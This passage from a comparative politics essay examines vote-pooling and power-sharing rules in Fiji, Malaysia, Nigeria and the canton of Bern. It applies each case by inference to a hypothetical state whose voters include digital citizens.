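The dispute is largely about which of these two rankings is more realistic. Horowitz holds that many voters in divided societies will rank a moderate from the other group above some candidates from their own. Fraenkel and Grofman think this is rare, particularly after a war, and cite Northern Ireland, where most vote transfers stayed within the same bloc. They also point out that Horowitz's 1991 book on South Africa suggested making second or third preferences compulsory, in case voters were reluctant to support candidates from another group.

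In Fiji, far more votes transferred away from moderate parties than towards them. Fraenkel and Grofman calculate that half of all transferred votes in the open seats in 1999 went from a moderate party to a hard-line one, while 15 per cent went the other way. In 2001 the figures were 40 and 12 per cent. Moderate parties won 49 per cent of first preferences in 1999 but 32 per cent of the seats. In 2001 they won 21 per cent of first preferences and 4 per cent of the seats. With the same votes, proportional representation would have given the moderates about 15 seats in 2001 instead of three.

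Horowitz replied that Fiji had never given the system a fair trial. Candidates for the reserved seats, nearly two-thirds of the total, needed votes only from their own group, which rewarded extreme positions. He considered the 25 open seats too few and not mixed enough. He described the constitution as the product of "murky compromises" between his approach and Lijphart's. He also attributed much of the gap between votes and seats to constituencies of unequal size, an explanation that Fraenkel and Grofman reject.

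The reserved seats partly explain the NFP's defeat. No indigenous Fijian could vote in the 19 Indo-Fijian seats, so Reddy's willingness to compromise could win him nothing there, and the FLP took all 19. But AV's tendency to exaggerate a lead also hurt the NFP, whose 32 per cent of the vote would have earned it about six of those seats under proportional representation.

Horowitz's complaint about the open seats is weaker, because only two of the 25 had a minority below 15 per cent, and he had once expected AV to work in Sri Lankan districts where Tamils were 10 to 12 per cent of voters. He had also advised Fiji to have one member per district, although larger districts with several members might have been easier to make ethnically mixed, because rural Indo-Fijians were concentrated in two provinces. Even so, 70 per cent of transfers in the open seats crossed the ethnic divide in 1999 and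 47 per cent did in 2001, but politicians obtained these votes without compromising on the issues that divided the two groups.

Fraenkel and Grofman's case depends partly on calling the FLP hard-line. They classify parties by their attitude to the 1997 constitution, but Chaudhry had signed the final proposal, and in 1999 he campaigned mostly on living standards. If the FLP counts as moderate, the first election looks more like a victory for a multi-ethnic alliance, as Horowitz originally saw it. The second election is harder for him to defend, and he has accepted that its outcome did not favour moderates. He still argues that AV makes moderate results more likely, though not certain, and that divided societies should therefore "follow the odds".

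Party officials chose the ranking for nine voters in ten, so Fiji's results show how party leaders use that power but not how ordinary voters would have ranked the parties. Leaders used it to remove a government in 1999 and to keep the FLP out in 2001. Compulsory rankings made this easier, since a party had to put somebody next to last. Fraenkel and Grofman think such accidental alliances are much less likely where voters can stop ranking whenever they like.

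### Did guaranteed ministries undercut the deals?

Horowitz also blamed the cabinet rule. He wrote that a small party could run on exclusive ethnic demands, make no deal with anyone and "still end up in a government". Yash Ghai, a constitutional lawyer who advised the NFP and the FLP during the review, made a similar argument. Fraenkel wrote that the two halves of the constitution worked "at cross-purposes", partly because the cabinet was supposed to be proportional while the parliament that produced it was not. Bogaards finds some evidence for a clash but says the effect is hard to measure because conditions for vote pooling were poor from the start.

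The first election, in 1999, offers little support for Horowitz's claim. Parties knew about the cabinet rule and still formed two rival multi-ethnic alliances before the vote. The guarantee also did little for very small parties, which could not count on winning the eight seats it required. Chaudhry's cabinet left out the SVT, which had exactly eight, and included two parties that had fewer. By 2001 nobody could have been sure that a prime minister would honour the rule.

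The constitutional guarantee of cabinet seats was the most likely cause of the shared cabinet in 2006. By then each group had united behind one dominant party, and neither party depended much on the other side's votes, so elections gave them little reason to cooperate. Qarase had a majority of his own and had spent years keeping the FLP at a distance, so he had little apparent reason to invite it into government without a legal duty to do so. The shared cabinet was too brief to show whether sharing office would have moderated either party.

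### From AV to the referendum debate of 2026

A new constitution in 2013 abolished the reserved seats, AV and the cabinet rule. Fiji now elects parliament by proportional representation, with the whole country as one district, and voters choose individual candidates from party lists. Bainimarama's party won outright majorities in 2014 and 2018. Rabuka became prime minister again after the 2022 election, in a coalition that includes the NFP, his partner when he lost the 1999 election.

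The coalition is divided over a bill to amend the 2013 constitution. Rabonu (2026), in *Constitution Amendment Bill passes second reading*, reports that members backed it on 2 October by 38 votes to five, with nine abstentions. The NFP's leader, Biman Prasad, stressed that voting to send the bill to a committee did not mean agreeing with all of it. To become law, the bill needs the support of two-thirds of parliament and then a majority of voters in a referendum. *National Referendum expected on 9th December* (fijivillage, 2026) reports that the government provisionally set that date for the referendum, on condition that parliament passed the bill first.

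At a public debate in late October, the NFP and the third coalition party, SODELPA, said they would not support the bill in its current form (Naimatau, *Constitution vote hangs in balance*, 2026). In mid-November Rabuka was still seeking the two-thirds majority and warned that the bill would die with the current parliament if members rejected it (fijivillage, *Bill will die with current Parliament if rejected*, 2026). A separate commission on electoral law had finished its report by June (Fiji Sun, *PM says next election due between December 24 and early February 2027*, 2026). Fiji must hold its next general election by 6 February 2027.

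### Thousands of identical ballots

Vote pooling depends on competition within each group. In 1999, both of Fiji's main groups had several parties, and no candidate won a majority of first preferences in 18 of the 25 open seats. By 2006, most of that competition had disappeared.

It also needs voters' lower preferences to differ and to respond to what politicians offer. Fiji's party tickets removed much of this variety. An FLP candidate in Nadroga who wanted the FAP's votes had to bargain with a few officials and didn't need to persuade any of the 1,667 people who cast them.

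Copies of a digital mind could all vote the same way without a party ticket. This is an inference from how AV works, since no election has included digital citizens. Suppose 5,000 copies of one digital citizen have the same opinions and rank the candidates in the same order. In every round of the count, all 5,000 ballots count for the same candidate, and if that candidate is eliminated, they all move to the next one. The result is the same as if one voter had cast a ballot worth 5,000 votes.

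A politician can't win a fifth of such a bloc's second preferences with a modest promise about electricity prices, because all of them go to one candidate. If the copies respond to promises, rivals may offer them far more than they would offer 5,000 people with mixed views, because a small change of mind could move every vote at once. As the VLV did in Lami, the copies could also accidentally elect hard-liners, by ranking a moderate government last and a hard-line human party just above it.

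Giving identical ballots less weight would not solve this. Everyone in a Fijian constituency who ticked the same party cast the same ranking, so the rule would penalize loyal supporters of any large party. Copies could also escape it by reordering the candidates at the bottom of their ballots.

If digital citizens disagreed among themselves, politicians would have more reason to court them individually. Copies might come to disagree as they took different jobs and gathered different memories. Suppose one digital party cares most about cheap electricity and another about the right to make copies. A moderate human candidate could win second preferences from the first party's voters by promising new power stations, without accepting the second party's demands. The digital parties would have a similar reason to seek human votes.

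This works only if some digital voters rank the moderate human above the rival digital party. If they all rank the other digital party second, their votes stay with digital candidates until none are left, as in Fraenkel and Grofman's example. Even votes that cross the divide may not lead to compromise. A human party and a digital party could trade preferences just to remove a government, as the FLP and its allies did in 1999, and put off their dispute over limits on copying until after they had won.

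## Malaysia: votes exchanged across groups until the majority stopped needing them

Malaysia is the oldest example of vote pooling in Horowitz's work, and its politicians pooled votes under first past the post, without the ranked ballots that Fiji used. Malaya, now the peninsular part of Malaysia, became independent from Britain in 1957. According to Lim in *Electoral Politics in Malaysia*, its population was then almost half Malay, 37 per cent Chinese and 11 per cent Indian. Parties from all three groups formed a coalition called the Alliance, later the Barisan Nasional (BN), which governed until 2018.

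### How the Alliance pooled votes

The Alliance began as a way to defeat a multi-ethnic party. Onn bin Ja'afar, the founding president of UMNO, the main Malay party, had left to start it because UMNO refused to admit non-Malays. When Britain held Malaya's first town council elections, starting with Kuala Lumpur in 1952, most towns had non-Malay majorities, and UMNO had little hope of beating Onn with Malay votes alone. Horowitz (2018), in *Interethnic Vote Pooling, Institutional Frailty, and the Malaysian Elections of 2018*, recounts how UMNO's leader in Kuala Lumpur made a pact with the local leader of the Malayan Chinese Association (MCA), although the MCA's leadership favoured Onn. The pact won there and then in one town after another. The main Indian party joined after Indian leaders had campaigned unsuccessfully for reserved seats. In 1955 the Alliance won 51 of the 52 seats in the first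 national election.

First past the post rewards such pacts where constituencies are mixed. In an invented constituency of 100 voters, UMNO has 28 supporters, a harder-line Malay party 22, the MCA 20 and a harder-line Chinese party 30. If all four stand, the Chinese hard-liners win. If the MCA stands aside and its supporters vote for UMNO, UMNO wins with 48. UMNO can then stand aside for the MCA in another constituency. In Alor Star in 1955, the MCA's Lee Thean Hin won 27,897 votes in a constituency with fewer than 3,000 non-Malay voters, so about 25,000 Malays must have voted for him.

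Each side also made concessions on policy. UMNO promised to settle the citizenship of non-Malays before independence, and MCA leaders accepted Malay political control. Horowitz credits the bargain with establishing the principle that a single-race government was illegitimate.

### Consociation or ordinary coalition?

Lijphart classified Malaysia as consociational in 1977. Horowitz considers this classification a mistake that others have repeated. He argues that Malaysia had no grand coalition, since Malay and Chinese opposition parties stayed outside the government. Minorities had no veto, and Malays received much more than a proportional share of government posts and money.

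Bogaards looks for power-sharing inside the coalition rather than in the constitution. He calls the Alliance a "consociational party", one that represents the country's groups within itself and accommodates them using all four of Lijphart's tools. He accepts that authoritarian rule and bias towards Malays made the arrangement less fair, and that it depended on vote pooling to survive.

Both descriptions fit the early Alliance, but they imply different levels of security for a minority. French speakers in Belgium keep half the cabinet posts however they vote, whereas the MCA's influence came from the votes it could deliver. No law obliged UMNO to listen to the MCA once those votes went to other parties. Horowitz's classification is therefore more useful on this point.

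### The Chinese partner loses its voters

The Alliance began losing support within two years of independence. In 1959 the prime minister, Tunku Abdul Rahman, rejected some of the MCA's claims, and many Chinese who had just become citizens turned to the opposition. The Alliance also lost Malay votes to PAS, an Islamic party. It responded with more pro-Malay policies and a large rural development programme, which alienated more non-Malays.

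After the 1969 election, Chinese opposition parties celebrated victories at state level, and a violent Malay reaction followed. The government suspended parliament for 21 months. UMNO then brought more parties into the coalition, which diluted the MCA's influence, and a new generation of Malay leaders introduced preferences for Malays in business, education and employment.

*Balancing the Risks of Corrective Surgery* notes that people often hold up this programme, the New Economic Policy, as exemplary, because Malaysia grew fast, cut poverty dramatically and reduced inequality between groups without significant communal violence. But the policy also drove more Chinese and Indian voters away from the coalition, so the MCA had fewer votes to offer UMNO. About half of Chinese voters backed the opposition in most elections of the 1980s and 1990s. The coalition's Chinese and Indian parties won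 40 seats in 2004, 18 in 2008 and 11 in 2013.

Population change, as well as electoral rules, reduced UMNO's need for minority votes. Malays grew from almost half of the peninsula's population to about 60 per cent by around 2000.

### Votes of unequal weight

Rural areas of the peninsula are largely Malay, while Chinese voters are concentrated in towns. Rural constituencies have fewer voters than urban ones, which gives Malay voters more weight. The table uses figures from Lim, Malaysiakini and The Sun's *Undi18, automatic voter registration have worsened unequal constituency sizes*.

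| Area and date | Voters in largest constituency | Voters in smallest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaya, commission's plan of 1960 | 28,563 | 18,775 | 1.5 |
| Selangor state, 2018 | 178,190 | 40,863 | 4.4 |
| All Malaysia, end of 2021 | 303,430 | 28,290 | 10.7 |

The last ratio partly reflects generous representation for Sabah and Sarawak, the two Borneo states that joined in 1963, since the smallest constituency is in Sarawak. This does not explain the Selangor figures, which compare constituencies within one state.

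The largest constituency in both later rows is Bangi, near Kuala Lumpur. Although no boundaries changed, its electorate grew by about 125,000 in under four years, mainly because Malaysia lowered the voting age to 18 and began registering voters automatically. These changes added around 5.6 million voters nationwide. Bangi gained more voters than each of 177 other constituencies had in total.

Ethnicity does not explain all of the inequality. Some oversized urban constituencies have Malay majorities, and Malaysiakini suggests that mapmakers made them large to gather enough scattered UMNO supporters. *Playing the (non)ethnic card* finds that the 2002 redrawing markedly reduced the electoral system's ethnic bias but made constituencies more unequal in size. The redrawing followed a split among Malays over the dismissal and imprisonment of Deputy Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim. Horowitz observes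 that the coalition sometimes created more mixed constituencies after losing Malay support, when minority votes became valuable to it again.

### The opposition learns to pool votes

In 2013 the BN lost the popular vote but kept its majority of seats. Parliament approved another set of boundaries in March 2018, which altered 98 constituencies on the peninsula, according to RSIS (2018). In Bangi, the new boundaries changed the electorate from 49 per cent Chinese and 39 per cent Malay to the reverse.

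The BN lost anyway that May. Pakatan Harapan (PH), the opposing coalition, consisted of Anwar's multi-ethnic party, the mainly Chinese Democratic Action Party (DAP) and two Malay-led parties, including that of Mahathir Mohamad, the former prime minister who had dismissed Anwar. PH and an ally won 122 of the 222 seats with just under half the vote. The DAP's Chinese candidate held Bangi with 65 per cent of the vote. In Seremban, another DAP candidate received 9,000 more votes than there were non-Malay voters, so thousands of Malays must have supported him.

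Horowitz counts this as vote pooling in both directions. PH won 73 of the 83 constituencies where no group made up more than 70 per cent of voters, though Horowitz concedes that it might have won many of them without a pact. *Four arenas* (2020) attributes UMNO's defeat largely to splits within the elite. Both explanations can be true, because splits among Malay leaders divided the Malay vote and made Chinese and Indian votes decisive again.

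That government did not last. Malaysia had three prime ministers between the 2018 and 2022 elections (Lee and Hutchinson, *GE2022 in Perspective*). The 2022 election, contested by 36 parties and five coalitions, produced the country's first hung parliament. PH and the BN, which had campaigned as rivals, then formed a government under Anwar. They made this pact after the vote, whereas Horowitz recommends making pacts beforehand.

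The partners became rivals again in the state elections of 2026. In July the BN won 48 of Johor's 56 seats and PH won the other eight (AsiaOne, *Malaysia PM's coalition routed by key partner in Johor state poll*, 2026). The BN then allied with Perikatan Nasional (PN), which includes PAS, and together they won a supermajority in Negeri Sembilan in August (CNA, *Negeri Sembilan polls*, 2026). In November they won 24 of Melaka's 28 seats, and PH kept only four urban seats with Chinese majorities (AsiaOne, *Setback for Anwar's coalition as BN-PN sweeps 24 of 28 seats*, 2026).

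*All you need to know about Malacca polls results* (Kamarulzaman, 2026) describes a "Malay unity wave" and near-perfect transfers of votes between the BN and PN. Vote transfers once joined Malay and Chinese voters but now work mainly between Malay-based parties, although the MCA is still in the BN. The next general election is at most 15 months away, according to *After 3 successive state election setbacks, can PM Anwar turn the tide* (Lopez, 2026).

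### How vote pooling degrades

Horowitz's degradation argument has five steps:

1. A majority's leaders would rather govern alone than share power.
2. They court minority voters only when they can't win without them, usually because another party is competing for the majority's votes.
3. Once in government, the majority's party can influence boundaries and other rules that decide how many minority votes it needs.
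4. Divided states seldom have courts and commissions strong enough to stop it, because such institutions usually develop after democracy does.
5. As the majority's party needs fewer minority votes, it concedes less. Minority voters leave the coalition, and its minority partner has even less to offer.

Malaysia supports most of this, but events there did not follow such a clear order. Tunku Abdul Rahman offended the MCA's voters before anyone redrew the constituencies, so unequal districts protected UMNO from a loss that its own policies had already caused. Unequal districts were also part of the original bargain. In 1953 he assured his party that the way constituencies were drawn would safeguard the Malays' position, and the rules for the 1955 election allowed rural constituencies to have half the population of urban ones.

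The 2018 election shows that a decline in vote pooling can reverse. UMNO had weakened its own multi-ethnic coalition, but a rival coalition took up vote pooling once Malay voters were divided. By 2026 many of those voters had reunited, and the incentive to pool votes was weakening again.

### An independent commission that did its job

Malaya began with an independent election commission of the kind Horowitz hopes could prevent degradation. The British-appointed body that drafted the 1957 constitution gave the commission's members the same security of tenure as judges, and allowed the number of voters in a constituency to differ from the state average by no more than 15 per cent.

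In 1960 the commission applied this limit and produced the most equal plan in the table. UMNO's leaders complained because the plan gave more weight to urban voters, who had stopped supporting the Alliance. Apparently to get rid of the commission's chairman, Parliament amended the constitution so that the government could remove any commissioner who had other paid work. He kept his post because another clause protected his terms of office.

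The Alliance then changed the rules for drawing constituency boundaries. A constitutional amendment in 1962 cancelled the commission's plan and gave parliament the final say over boundaries. Another in 1973 removed the numerical limit on how much the boundaries could favour rural voters. The Alliance had won 74 of 104 seats in 1959 with only 52 per cent of the vote, which gave it more than the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution.

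The commission's independence therefore protected its chairman but not his plan. By 2018 Horowitz was describing the commission as compliant and the judiciary as mostly accommodating. Even a less accommodating court would have struggled to enforce a limit that was no longer in the constitution. The commission's deputy chairman says the present imbalance between states is consistent with the constitution, according to Sinar Daily's *Selangor, Terengganu lag as voter numbers far outstrip parliamentary seats*.

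A size limit might have survived if parliament could change it only with majorities among both Malay and non-Malay members, though the Alliance's own Chinese and Indian members might still have voted to remove it. This requirement would be a mutual veto, so centripetal design may need at least one consociational guarantee to protect its electoral rules.

Politicians are arguing over the boundaries again. A proposal for more seats in the Borneo states is due next year (Nizam's *Cadangan tambah kerusi Parlimen Sabah, Sarawak tahun depan* (2026)). If parliament approves it, the Election Commission will review constituencies nationwide (The Star's *EC will review electoral boundaries nationwide after Parliament approval* (2026)). Malaysiakini's *More Borneo seats needed* (2026) covers a demand for extra seats in the "Malay belt", although its data show that most seats on the peninsula's east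 coast already have too few voters. One member of parliament wants the largest constituency to have at most twice as many voters as the smallest (Free Malaysia Today's *No seat should have twice the voters of another, says Pulai MP* (2026)).

### Assigning digital citizens to districts

Vote pooling needs mixed districts, which are hard to draw where groups live apart. Digital citizens might have no home except the servers that run them. If the law assigned them to districts by server location, server owners could move voters between districts. A mixed state could instead assign digital citizens by lottery, which would make every district mixed. Any prediction of how this would work is an inference from Malaysia, where every voter has an address.

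Suppose the state of 10 million humans and 3 million digital citizens has 100 districts, and the lottery gives each one 100,000 human voters and 30,000 digital voters. In each district, 55,000 humans support a hard-line human party and 45,000 support a moderate one. The hard-liners win every seat if the moderates and the digital party run against each other.

With a pact like the Alliance's, the digital party stands aside in most districts and the moderates win by 75,000 to 55,000. In the other districts, the moderates stand aside for a digital candidate. If all 45,000 of the moderates' supporters vote, more than 35,000 must back that candidate to defeat the hard-liner. Each partner needs the other's voters, so both have a reason to compromise on energy or copying before the election.

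The lottery would leave digital citizens without a safe seat. If the pact failed, their 23 per cent of the vote would win them no seats, whereas districts of their own would guarantee them about 23. Because the districts are so alike, a small shift in opinion could also give one party nearly all 100 seats and the power to change the lottery.

Officials who controlled the assignments could destroy the pact without making anyone move house. If they reassigned 20,001 digital citizens from each of 51 districts to the other 49, the hard-liners would win those 51 seats by one vote each and have a majority in parliament with 42 per cent of the national vote. The smaller districts would have 109,999 voters, which Malaya's 15 per cent limit would narrowly rule out but a two-to-one limit would allow. Neither limit would stop officials from keeping all districts equal in size and putting nearly all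 digital citizens in 23 of them, so that the hard-liners could win the other 77 without any digital votes.

Companies that create voters could have the same effect. If a company could choose where its new digital citizens voted, about a million trained to support the hard-liners would be enough to win 51 of the 100 districts. A lottery would scatter them across all the districts, so the company would need about two million, which would only double its cost.

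A waiting period before new citizens could vote would give others time to respond. But a government could abolish it, as the Alliance did in 1960 with Malaya's rule requiring six months' residence in a constituency. A waiting period also wouldn't help humans if the digital population grew to 30 million. Each district would then have 300,000 digital citizens and 100,000 humans, and a united digital party could win every seat without any human votes.

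## Nigeria and the canton of Bern: winners who need support in more than one group

Most elections count only how many votes a candidate has, so a group that grows large enough can win without anyone else's support. In Nigeria and the Swiss canton of Bern, it also matters where the votes come from. Under Nigeria's distribution requirement, the president must win a minimum share of the vote in most parts of the country. Bern fills one seat in its government by multiplying each candidate's votes in two electorates, so a poor result in either lowers the candidate's score.

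### A quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states

Nigeria's largest groups are the Hausa-Fulani in the north, the Yoruba in the south-west and the Igbo in the south-east. To win the presidency, a candidate needs more votes than any rival and, as Mueller, Bühlmann and Zuber note in *Squaring the Circle* (2018), at least 25 per cent of the vote in at least two-thirds of the states. That means 24 of Nigeria's 36 states. A candidate who won every vote in the 19 northern states and none elsewhere would fall five states short, however large their national lead.

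Horowitz explains the rule's adoption by its timing. In 1978 Nigeria was emerging from pogroms, a civil war and a dozen years of dictatorship. Everyone feared more ethnic conflict, and no group knew whether it would be the next victim, so each had reason to want protection. He compares this to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Such moments are rare, because negotiators usually think they know which institutions will benefit them. The founders of a mixed state would share that uncertainty only if neither side could predict how fast the digital population would grow.

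The first election under the rule, in 1979, led to a court case over how to count two-thirds of the 19 states Nigeria then had, which is 12⅔. Shehu Shagari won the most votes nationally and passed 25 per cent in 12 states, but he had only about 20 per cent in Kano, his thirteenth-best state. The electoral commission decided that he needed a quarter of two-thirds of Kano's votes, or about 17 per cent, and the Supreme Court upheld his victory.

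The dispute over the 2023 election was partly about the capital. Bola Tinubu won with 37 per cent of the vote, against 29 per cent for Atiku Abubakar and 25 per cent for Peter Obi. He passed 25 per cent in more than 24 states but won just under 20 per cent in the Federal Capital Territory around Abuja. The constitution requires a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states "and the Federal Capital Territory", and his opponents argued that he needed 25 per cent there too. The courts held that the territory counts like any other state, and the Supreme Court dismissed the last appeals that October. The losers also complained that the electoral commission had failed to publish polling-station results online as promised, a problem that a distribution requirement cannot solve.

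The losing side may still reject a winner who meets the requirement. In 2011 Goodluck Jonathan, a southerner, won more than 25 per cent of the vote in 31 states, yet riots in the north after his victory killed more than 800 people. The threshold is also low enough that a candidate can become president, as Tinubu did, even though most voters chose someone else.

### When nobody qualifies

If no candidate meets both conditions, Nigeria holds a second election between the candidate with the most votes and whichever remaining candidate came first in the most states, who need not be the national runner-up. The winner must again have a quarter of the vote in two-thirds of the states. If neither candidate does, the same two face each other a third time, and a simple majority decides. Nigeria has never needed these extra rounds.

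Indonesia adopted a version of the rule in 2002 and Kenya in 2010. In both countries, a candidate needs more than half of the national vote. A candidate also needs at least 25 per cent of the vote in more than half of the 47 counties in Kenya, or at least 20 per cent in more than half of the provinces in Indonesia. If nobody qualifies in either country, the top two candidates go to a run-off, and whoever gets more votes wins. Indonesia held a run-off in 2004 because no candidate had a national majority. Indonesia's 2014 election had only two candidates, and the Constitutional Court ruled beforehand that the provincial requirement did not apply to two-candidate elections.

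All three countries therefore drop the regional test in the last round. This keeps the presidency from being left vacant, as Lebanon's has been twice, each time for more than two years. But it also gives a majority group a reason to make the first round fail, since its candidate can win the last round without support from other groups.

### Bern's guaranteed seat

About 8 per cent of people in the canton of Bern speak French as their first language, and more than half of them live in the Bernese Jura, a mostly French-speaking region in the north-west. In March 2026 the region had 32,745 eligible voters, or 4.4 per cent of the canton's total. The canton's *Constitution* guarantees the Bernese Jura one of the seven seats in the cantonal government. Only French-speaking citizens who live in the region can stand for that seat, but the whole canton votes.

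Until the 1990s, the Bernese Jura's seat went to the candidate from the region with the most votes across the canton. Benjamin Hofstetter won it this way in 1986, although Geneviève Aubry had nearly twice as many votes in the Bernese Jura. French-speaking politicians complained that the German-speaking majority had chosen their representative for them, much as Bosnia's Croat parties later complained about Željko Komšić. Two mathematicians proposed a formula in 1987. A parliamentary committee at first rejected it as "too complicated", but the region's municipalities insisted, and voters approved it in 1993 as part of a new constitution.

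The formula is the geometric mean, the square root of two numbers multiplied together:

score = √(votes in the Bernese Jura × votes in the whole canton)

The candidate with the highest score wins the seat, although anyone elected in the first round also needs an absolute majority across the canton. Under the cantonal law, quoted in the Conseil-exécutif's *Élections cantonales* (2026), the score is the square root of the product of the two votes; Bogaards mistakenly writes "sum". Adding the two numbers would let the canton-wide vote far outweigh the regional one. Using vote shares instead of vote totals doesn't change the ranking, since it divides every candidate's score by the same amount.

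The table shows the leading candidates in four elections, with figures from Mueller and colleagues and, for 2026, from the Conseil-exécutif, the canton's government.

| Election | Candidate | Votes in the Bernese Jura | Votes in the whole canton | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 (old rule) | Hofstetter (elected) | 3,813 | 69,054 | 16,227 |
| 1986 (old rule) | Aubry | 7,339 | 60,391 | 21,053 |
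| 2006 | Perrenoud (elected) | 3,672 | 79,251 | 17,059 |
| 2006 | Zuber | 4,900 | 5,980 | 5,413 |
| 2014 | Perrenoud (elected) | 5,889 | 86,468 | 22,566 |
| 2014 | Bühler | 4,919 | 94,957 | 21,612 |
| 2026 | Schnegg (elected) | 5,363 | 108,022 | 24,069 |
| 2026 | Gullotti | 4,189 | 87,956 | 19,195 |

In 2014 Philippe Perrenoud trailed Manfred Bühler by 8,489 votes across the canton but won because he led by 970 in the Bernese Jura. Adding each candidate's cantonal and regional votes would have elected Bühler, by 99,876 to 92,357. In 2006 Maxime Zuber, who wanted the region to leave Bern for the neighbouring canton of Jura, came first in the Bernese Jura but lost under the rule because he had almost no support elsewhere. *Squaring the Circle*, which Zuber later co-wrote with two others, assesses the rule very favourably.

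The drawback of this rule is that votes have unequal weight. Staatskanzlei des Kantons Bern's *Regierungsratswahl 29.03.2026* (2026), which gives the official results, states that the calculation favours voters in the Bernese Jura. One more vote there would have raised Pierre Alain Schnegg's score about as much as 21 more votes elsewhere in the canton. Mueller and colleagues call the region's residents "super-voters" but consider the rule an almost ideal compromise between protecting a minority and respecting the majority. They report that even the losers in 2014 did not challenge it.

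Bern is an easy test, however, because its main parties divide by ideology and compete in both languages, so a French-speaking socialist can expect votes from German-speaking socialists. In nine rounds of voting between 1994 and 2018, the rule changed one result. The rule also does not necessarily favour moderates. The geometric mean would have elected Aubry, a hard-liner against the separatists, over the more moderate Hofstetter.

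### A proposal for Bosnia

The political scientist Daniel Bochsler proposed the geometric mean for a much more divided country, Bosnia and Herzegovina, in a 2010 presentation on electoral reform, *Kako obezbijediti zastupljenost narodâ bez diskriminacije*. Voters in both halves of the country, the Federation and the Serb-run Republika Srpska, would choose among the same candidates for the state presidency, and each candidate's votes in one half would be multiplied by their votes in the other. His example has three candidates.

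| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes in the Federation | 150,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Votes in Republika Srpska | 350,000 | 250,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 500,000 | 520,000 |
| Geometric mean | 229,129 | 250,000 | 100,000 |

If each half elected its own member, A and C would win, and in a single national count C would win. The geometric mean elects B, who has solid support in both halves but leads in neither. Bochsler (2012), in *Non-discriminatory Rules and Ethnic Representation*, presents the rule as one of several that could keep all three peoples represented while giving non-nationalist candidates a better chance.

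In *From Dayton to Bernese Jura*, Pepić and Kasapović (2023) would apply the geometric mean only to the Croat seat, using results in municipalities with Croat majorities, so that voters in mostly Bosniac areas could no longer so easily decide who holds it. Bochsler proposes the same formula for a different purpose, to make candidates seek votes from other groups. The October 2022 version of Bosnian law, reproduced in International IDEA's *Electoral system for the president*, still gave the seat to the Croat candidate with the most votes.

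### Two rolls, one list of candidates

No country has used either rule for digital citizens, so the rest of this section is inference. Suppose a mixed state elects a president and keeps separate rolls for humans and digital citizens. Unlike voters on the communal rolls of Cyprus and Fiji, both groups choose among the same three candidates, and the state uses the rolls only to count each group's votes separately. Everyone votes. As in the earlier examples, there are 10 million humans and either 3 million or 30 million digital citizens.

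| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of human votes | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Share of digital votes | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Share of all votes, 3 million digital citizens | 48.5% | 35% | 16.5% |
| Share of all votes, 30 million digital citizens | 22.5% | 35% | 42.5% |
| Geometric mean of the two shares | 0.245 | 0.350 | 0.166 |

If the candidate with the most votes won, X would become president while digital citizens were few, and Z would win once they were many, even if nobody had changed their mind. Y wins both times under the geometric mean. A Nigerian-style minimum of 25 per cent on each roll also leaves only Y, because X falls short among digital citizens and Z falls short among humans.

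The size of a roll does not affect the result because the formula uses each candidate's share of the vote on that roll. If the digital population grows tenfold and its opinions stay the same, X still has 10 per cent of the digital vote, Y 35 and Z 55.

Under Bern's own formula, the winner could change with the number of digital citizens, because the formula multiplies the minority's votes by everyone's. If a mixed state multiplied each candidate's share of digital votes by their share of all votes, Y would win with 3 million digital citizens, but Z would win with 30 million, by 0.483 to 0.350. Bochsler's version is the better one to copy because it keeps the two electorates separate.

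The formula also encourages a candidate who is popular in one group to campaign in the other. X has the support of 60 per cent of humans and 10 per cent of digital citizens, so one more percentage point among digital citizens would raise X's product of shares six times as much as one more point among humans. A 25 per cent minimum also encourages X to seek digital citizens' votes, but only until X reaches 25 per cent.

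A minimum is stricter with only two rolls than in Nigeria, where a candidate can fail in 12 states and still win. If more than 75 per cent of humans backed one candidate, no other candidate could qualify, so a united group would nearly have a veto over the presidency. Suppose Y withdraws and X takes 90 per cent of human votes and 20 per cent of digital votes, leaving Z with 10 and 80. Neither qualifies. If the state then held a run-off by simple majority, the result would still depend on population: X would win if there were 3 million digital citizens, and Z would win if there were 30 million.

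The geometric mean always produces a winner unless there is an exact tie. Here X would become president, by 0.424 to 0.283, even though four in five digital citizens had voted against X. The method can't produce a winner with broad support when no candidate has it.

### What copying could still change

Copying digital minds could still shift power between digital factions, though it would no longer give digital citizens as a whole more power over the presidency. With 3 million digital citizens, X has 300,000 digital votes and Y has 1,050,000. A company that created 312,501 digital citizens, all loyal to X, would raise X's score just above Y's. To meet the 25 per cent minimum instead, it would have to create 600,000. Makers would gain most by copying supporters of a candidate whom humans already liked.

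Z has so little human support that the same tactic would take more than 5.7 million copies. Combining the geometric mean with the 25 per cent minimum would block Z, which would still fall short among humans, but that many new voters would also reduce Y's support to 12 per cent of the digital roll, so nobody would qualify. The state would still need limits on copying, or a waiting period before new citizens could vote.

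The weight of a single vote would also change. With 3 million digital citizens, one more digital vote would help Y about 3.3 times as much as one more human vote. With 30 million, a human vote would help three times as much as a digital one. Humans could complain early on that their votes counted for less, and digital citizens could complain of the same thing later. The inequality is much smaller than in Bern, but it would keep growing with the digital population, and it would affect the head of state instead of one minister in seven.

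Bochsler offers a compromise that gives the larger electorate more weight. It squares the larger group's result, multiplies that by the smaller group's result, and takes the cube root. Y would still win with either digital population, although X would come close with 3 million digital citizens, scoring 0.330 to Y's 0.350. With 30 million, a human vote would help Y only 1.5 times as much as a digital one. The drawback is that size would matter again when the digital roll overtook the human one, because the extra weight would then pass to digital citizens. This would give makers a reason to reach that point quickly and humans a reason to delay it.

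Both rules also require the state to put every voter on exactly one roll, which would be hardest for uploaded humans and people with brain implants. Unequal weights would make the choice of roll matter more, since anyone who could plausibly claim to be either human or digital would have more influence on the shorter roll. With 30 million digital citizens, the human roll would be the shorter one.

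## The two designs compared in one state of humans and digital minds

Belgium, Lebanon, Cyprus and Northern Ireland relied mainly on guarantees. Malaysia, Fiji, Nigeria and the canton of Bern relied mainly on incentives, although Fiji and Bern also reserved seats for particular groups.

| Case | Main groups | Main tools | What lasted | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, since 1970 | 2 | Equal numbers in cabinet, vetoes, group autonomy | Peace; reform by agreement | Up to 541 days without a full federal government |
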